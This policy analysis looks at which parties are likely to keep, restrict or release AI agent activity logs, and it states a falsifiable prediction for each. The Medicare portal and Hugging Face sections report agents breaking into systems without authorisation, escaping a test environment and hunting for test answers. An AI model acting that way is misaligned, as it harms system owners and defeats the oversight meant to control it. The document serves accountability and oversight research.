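A company can store its agent's log where the agent can't change it, but will only do so if it wants a reliable log. Different parties are likely to make different choices depending on who controls the record, who could be blamed and how the log could be used as evidence. Each prediction about those choices needs to include an observation that would prove it wrong.

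### What agent products offer now

Good figures on how companies log their agents are scarce, but it is easier to see what agent products offer. In 2025, public documents for 30 prominent agents described detailed traces of actions and reasoning for only ten. Six more gave users a summary of the reasoning without details of the tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who reached a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, the documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual tasks.

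These counts cover only what companies publish about their products. A developer may keep far more logs on its own servers, and a customer may add its own logging.

It has since become easier to join up logs that different companies hold. Of those 30 agents, 20 could reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared technical standard. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *agent observability what to track first* explains that the July 2026 version of MCP standardises how a tool call carries a trace identifier, a reference number for the whole task. The same number could then appear in the accounting firm's log, in the log of the service that checks bank accounts, and in the log of any system that service calls. A deployer can no longer blame the technology so easily if its log covers only its own systems, though a trace identifier can't recover entries that another company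 never saved.

### Large deployers

A bank or large retailer with its own engineers can choose what its agents log, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The logs would show what managers told the agents to do, how often the agents went wrong and how quickly anyone reacted.

A large company's advantage in keeping that record is that it can pay people to read the log and fix what they find. Size alone doesn't make the record attractive. If the accounting firm had ten times as many clients, its engineers might get ten times the benefit from a log, but the firm would also have about ten times as many incidents.

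Large deployers will therefore probably keep detailed logs for their engineers and resist giving outsiders access. They will also tend to delete message text early, on a schedule their lawyers have approved. This prediction would be wrong if large deployers commonly gave customers full access when no contract or court required it, or if most of them saved little more than token counts and costs.

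### Small deployers

A small business usually buys a finished agent whose seller has already chosen the log's fields and default settings. The log would show the owner's instructions, and perhaps that nobody tested the agent before it started work. Few owners will think about the log until something goes wrong, so most will keep whatever the default settings save, which in 2025 was often very little.

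A seller could test the prediction that small deployers simply accept defaults by switching on full recording for 1,000 small customers. If the prediction is right, nearly all of them would leave it on. If 400 turned it off within a month, the prediction would be wrong, though fear of evidence would be only one possible reason. The seller could narrow down the reasons by giving half of the customers free storage and automatic removal of personal data.

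### Finance and health care

Regulated companies control their own logs, but a regulator can punish them for missing records. In finance, a log would show what an agent told customers and whether it followed compliance procedures. Firms are therefore likely to keep full logs where a record-keeping rule clearly applies, and less complete ones elsewhere.

Anthony Diana, a lawyer who advises financial companies, thinks most of them tell staff to consult the legal team before using AI with a customer, and accept the risk of other uses. Some firms keep internal material for longer, but it may not be in the write-once archives that regulated firms use to prevent changes. Diana was giving his impression from talking to clients, in a discussion with another speaker who worked for Smarsh, which sells archiving services.

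American privacy rules have long required hospitals and health insurers to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Those records can show who opened a patient's file, but not necessarily why an agent recommended refusing treatment. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that patients have sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems improperly denied care their doctors had recommended. A full log could show whether a doctor reviewed the refusal and what the doctor saw. Health insurers will probably keep more detailed records of who accessed patient data than of how decisions were made.

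The prediction for both industries would fail if the logs of internal agents were as complete as those that the rules clearly cover.

### Developers as keepers and defendants

A developer controls the records on its own servers, and those records may show that a deployer's prompt or the developer's own model was at fault. When a developer runs agents itself for training and testing, there is no deployer to blame.

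Developers need transcripts to improve their models, so they will probably record their own agents thoroughly. They are likely to publicise records that clear them, release records of misbehaviour more slowly, and limit what outsiders may publish. A developer that regularly released raw records of its agents' worst behaviour within days, before anyone else had noticed it, would prove this prediction wrong.

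### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

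| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists |

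OpenAI discovered its agent's June breach of a Medicare portal while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the review because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in a separate incident in July. The evidence had therefore existed for up to 54 days before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence on 19 July.

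OpenAI says reviewing the agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to a headline cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before telling the Australian government. It said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese openly criticised the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

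The delay is consistent with both the prediction and OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI reported a breach that Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed, which counts against any stronger claim that developers simply hide such records. OpenAI also used the records to defend itself, telling the agency in its first email that a review had found no sign that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

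Anthropic also cited its own records in its defence. It told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, Bot Mutiny reports. Such a review is useful evidence, but it can't reveal anything missing from the transcripts.

### What outside evaluators may read and publish

Both companies have since agreed to let outsiders examine some of their internal records. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its reports.

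METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

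The redactions didn't prevent criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither assessment was about an accident, so Anthropic might behave differently with a log that showed how its agent had injured someone.

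OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a few models, their raw reasoning traces and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

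Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce found a transcript of an internal model breaking into a government portal, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That makes agent logs more valuable to Apollo, because a transcript could confirm what an employee had said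 and so let Apollo publish it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The redaction rights fit the prediction that developers will try to control what outsiders publish, but letting evaluators disclose the redactions weakens that control. The unravelling argument often fails because outsiders don't know whether a silent company has any evidence. If METR reports that Anthropic removed evidence, readers know that it exists and can decide how suspicious to be.

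### Employees who approve an agent's actions

An employee who approves payments decides whether to approve each one, how long to spend on it and perhaps what to write in a comment box. The employer chose the software, the fields in the log and the number of requests. Like a pilot with a cockpit voice recorder, the employee can lose a job over what someone else's device records.

Some agents ask for approval only before risky steps such as payments, so an employee's name may appear in the log mainly beside the actions that can cause the largest losses. Suppose an employee must clear 480 requests in an eight-hour day, or one a minute, and spends 40 seconds on a request that turns out to be fraudulent. The employee looks careless if the log omits the length of the queue, but including it makes the manager who set the workload look responsible too.

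Employees will therefore probably resist fields that only record how long they take, and welcome fields that record their workload and what the screen showed. If they can't refuse to be recorded, some may weaken the log by leaving the comment box empty, or waiting a few seconds before each click so that no approval looks hurried.

An employer could test this by promising half of its approval teams, chosen at random, that it won't use the log to discipline anyone except for deliberate misconduct. If those teams wrote down no more doubts than the others, fear of discipline would be a poor explanation for why employees don't record their doubts. The test would work only if employees believed the promise.

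### Insurers

Insurers set their own prices, exclusions and conditions, and could use a log to judge how careful a company is before selling it a policy. After a loss, the log could show whether the policy covers it and whether another company should pay part of it. But a liability insurer pays when its customer is at fault, so it also loses money if the log proves that fault.

Suppose the accounting firm had insurance that covered everything above the first $100,000 of a loss. With the figures from the earlier model, keeping a log would raise the firm's expected payments by only $600 a year and the insurer's by $29,400. The firm would keep the log for its $10,000 operating benefit, at least until the insurer raised the premium. If the insurer excluded AI from the policy, the firm would bear the whole loss and again prefer no log.

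Some insurers may exclude agents from their coverage, which would leave them little reason to ask what agents log. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording drafted by Verisk. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a payment to a fraudster would more often fall under other kinds of insurance.

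Insurers will most likely exclude or limit coverage of AI at first, then require logs as they learn to price the risk. This prediction would be wrong if they kept covering agents for years without asking about logs, or if they asked but the answers didn't affect price or coverage.

### Business customers

The accounting firm's clients can choose another firm, negotiate their contracts and keep their own bank records. A full log could prove the firm's negligence, but it could also show that a client's bookkeeper confirmed a false account number or demanded that the agent skip checks to save time.

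Most clients will probably accept general assurances when they sign and want the full log only after losing money. Large clients are more likely to insist on detailed terms, because they have lawyers and their business matters more to the firm. The documents for the 30 agents are fairly consistent with this. Only five documented no compliance standard, so most sellers had some certificate or standard to show a customer, though a security certificate doesn't prove that the log of a particular payment is complete.

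If ordinary contracts began to specify how long to keep messages and what to record about approvals, this prediction would be wrong.

### Injured third parties

People harmed by someone else's agent usually have no control over its log, and may not know that an agent was involved. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person might have seen only a cancelled booking, while the agent's log could have recorded who gave the instruction and how the agent got into the system.

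Organisations with their own security records have a better chance. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test.

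Injured parties will usually want every relevant log once they know about the harm, but they may be less enthusiastic if the logs expose their own mistakes. OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach, for example, also showed that the portal would carry out an outsider's instructions without a password.

This prediction would be wrong if most victims who could get a full log chose to sue without it. Some might not need it. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without detailed data. The company would then need the log more than the victim would, to show that the obvious explanation was wrong.

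### Regulators and governments

Regulators can write logging rules, demand records and impose penalties. They would learn from a log how an agent caused harm, and perhaps whether the company had warnings. A log can also draw attention to a government's own delays. Australian officials took nine days to forward OpenAI's email to the prime minister's office and the country's AI safety institute, according to Information Age.

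Regulators will generally want agents to keep logs, but many will at first ask for short reports because they lack the staff to read millions of entries. Privacy regulators will often push for earlier deletion.

Arnold and Llerena show that some reporting laws require little. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this category covered the Hugging Face breach. When a report is mandatory, it must include little more than a date and a brief summary.

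They also warn that if the law requires a company to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do a weak one or none. Polinsky and Shavell's model of mandatory disclosure supports this concern.

Governments tend to ask for more records after an incident. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. A regulator that specified which fields the logs of ordinary business agents must contain, and inspected those logs before anything went wrong, would be doing much more than is predicted here.

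| Party | Likely response | Evidence so far | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large deployers | Keep detailed logs, restrict outsiders | Little direct evidence | Full access for customers without legal pressure, or logs of little more than costs |
| Small deployers | Keep whatever the default saves | Many products document little monitoring | Widespread changes to a full default |
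| Finance and health care | Keep what rules clearly cover, less elsewhere | Lawyers' impressions of finance, little on health | Equally full logs for internal agents |
| Developers | Keep much, control its release | Medicare delay, redaction rights | Prompt release of damaging raw records |
| Approving employees | Resist being timed, want their workload recorded | Pilots' history, little from agents | No change after a believable promise about discipline |
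| Insurers | Exclude or limit AI first, require logs later | Standard exclusions exist | Years of cover in which logs don't matter |
| Business customers | Accept assurances, want logs after a loss | Compliance standards are common | Detailed logging terms in ordinary contracts |
| Injured third parties | Want logs once they discover harm | Few public cases | Most sue without seeking available logs |
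| Regulators | Want logs, start with brief reports | State incident laws | Routine inspection against a list of fields |

### Who could change a reluctant deployer's choice

An insurer could refuse to pay unless the firm produced a full log. Under the policy described above, a firm without one would face another $29,400 a year in expected losses, which would give it a strong reason to keep full logs if it knew about the condition in advance.

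A discount for keeping logs would be harder to design. On the same assumptions, a careful firm at fault in 10% of incidents would cost the insurer $9,800 a year with a log and $29,400 without one. The accounting firm, at fault in 60%, would cost $58,800 with a log. The discount would make money for the insurer only if it attracted careful firms or led careless ones to improve.

The insurer could check the firm's settings, read a sample of entries and compare the number of logged payments with the number on the bank statement. A match wouldn't prove that the log included failed identity checks or recorded them accurately. An inspection at the start of the policy also couldn't show that the firm kept the same settings for the rest of the year.

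A client can also check whether the log is complete, because it knows what it sent. Suppose its contract lets it submit 20 test invoices during the year, some with deliberate errors, and later see their log entries. If the firm's log randomly missed one task in ten, there would be an 88% chance that at least one test was missing. The client could also check whether the entries included the warnings it expected.

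These tests wouldn't show what the firm recorded for other clients. They also wouldn't rule out the firm altering a real entry after a loss, so the client would also need the log's fingerprints. Above all, the client would need enough bargaining power to get the firm to agree to the contract. A company that brings in a third of the accounting firm's revenue might succeed, but a corner shop probably wouldn't.

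Governments could require outside audits, and the White House has taken a step in that direction. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

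These commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before an auditor had read any logs. None of the dated commitments specifically requires activity logs, although a company could include them among its controls.

An auditor with enough access could compare a developer's saved transcripts with its server records and look for missing runs. It could also check how quickly staff investigated warnings, and such checks might have shortened the 54 days in the Medicare case. The public would learn the results only if the auditor could publish them, and the evaluators' agreements suggest that developers will want to redact some of the evidence.

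An audit of a developer wouldn't reveal whether the accounting firm had switched off message recording on its own servers. The firm hasn't signed the White House commitments, and under zero data retention the developer might have no messages to compare with the firm's log. To cover the firm, a government would have to require audits of deployers too, or require developers to make logging a condition of using their models. The logging condition would be easier to enforce, but someone would still have to check that the firm complied.
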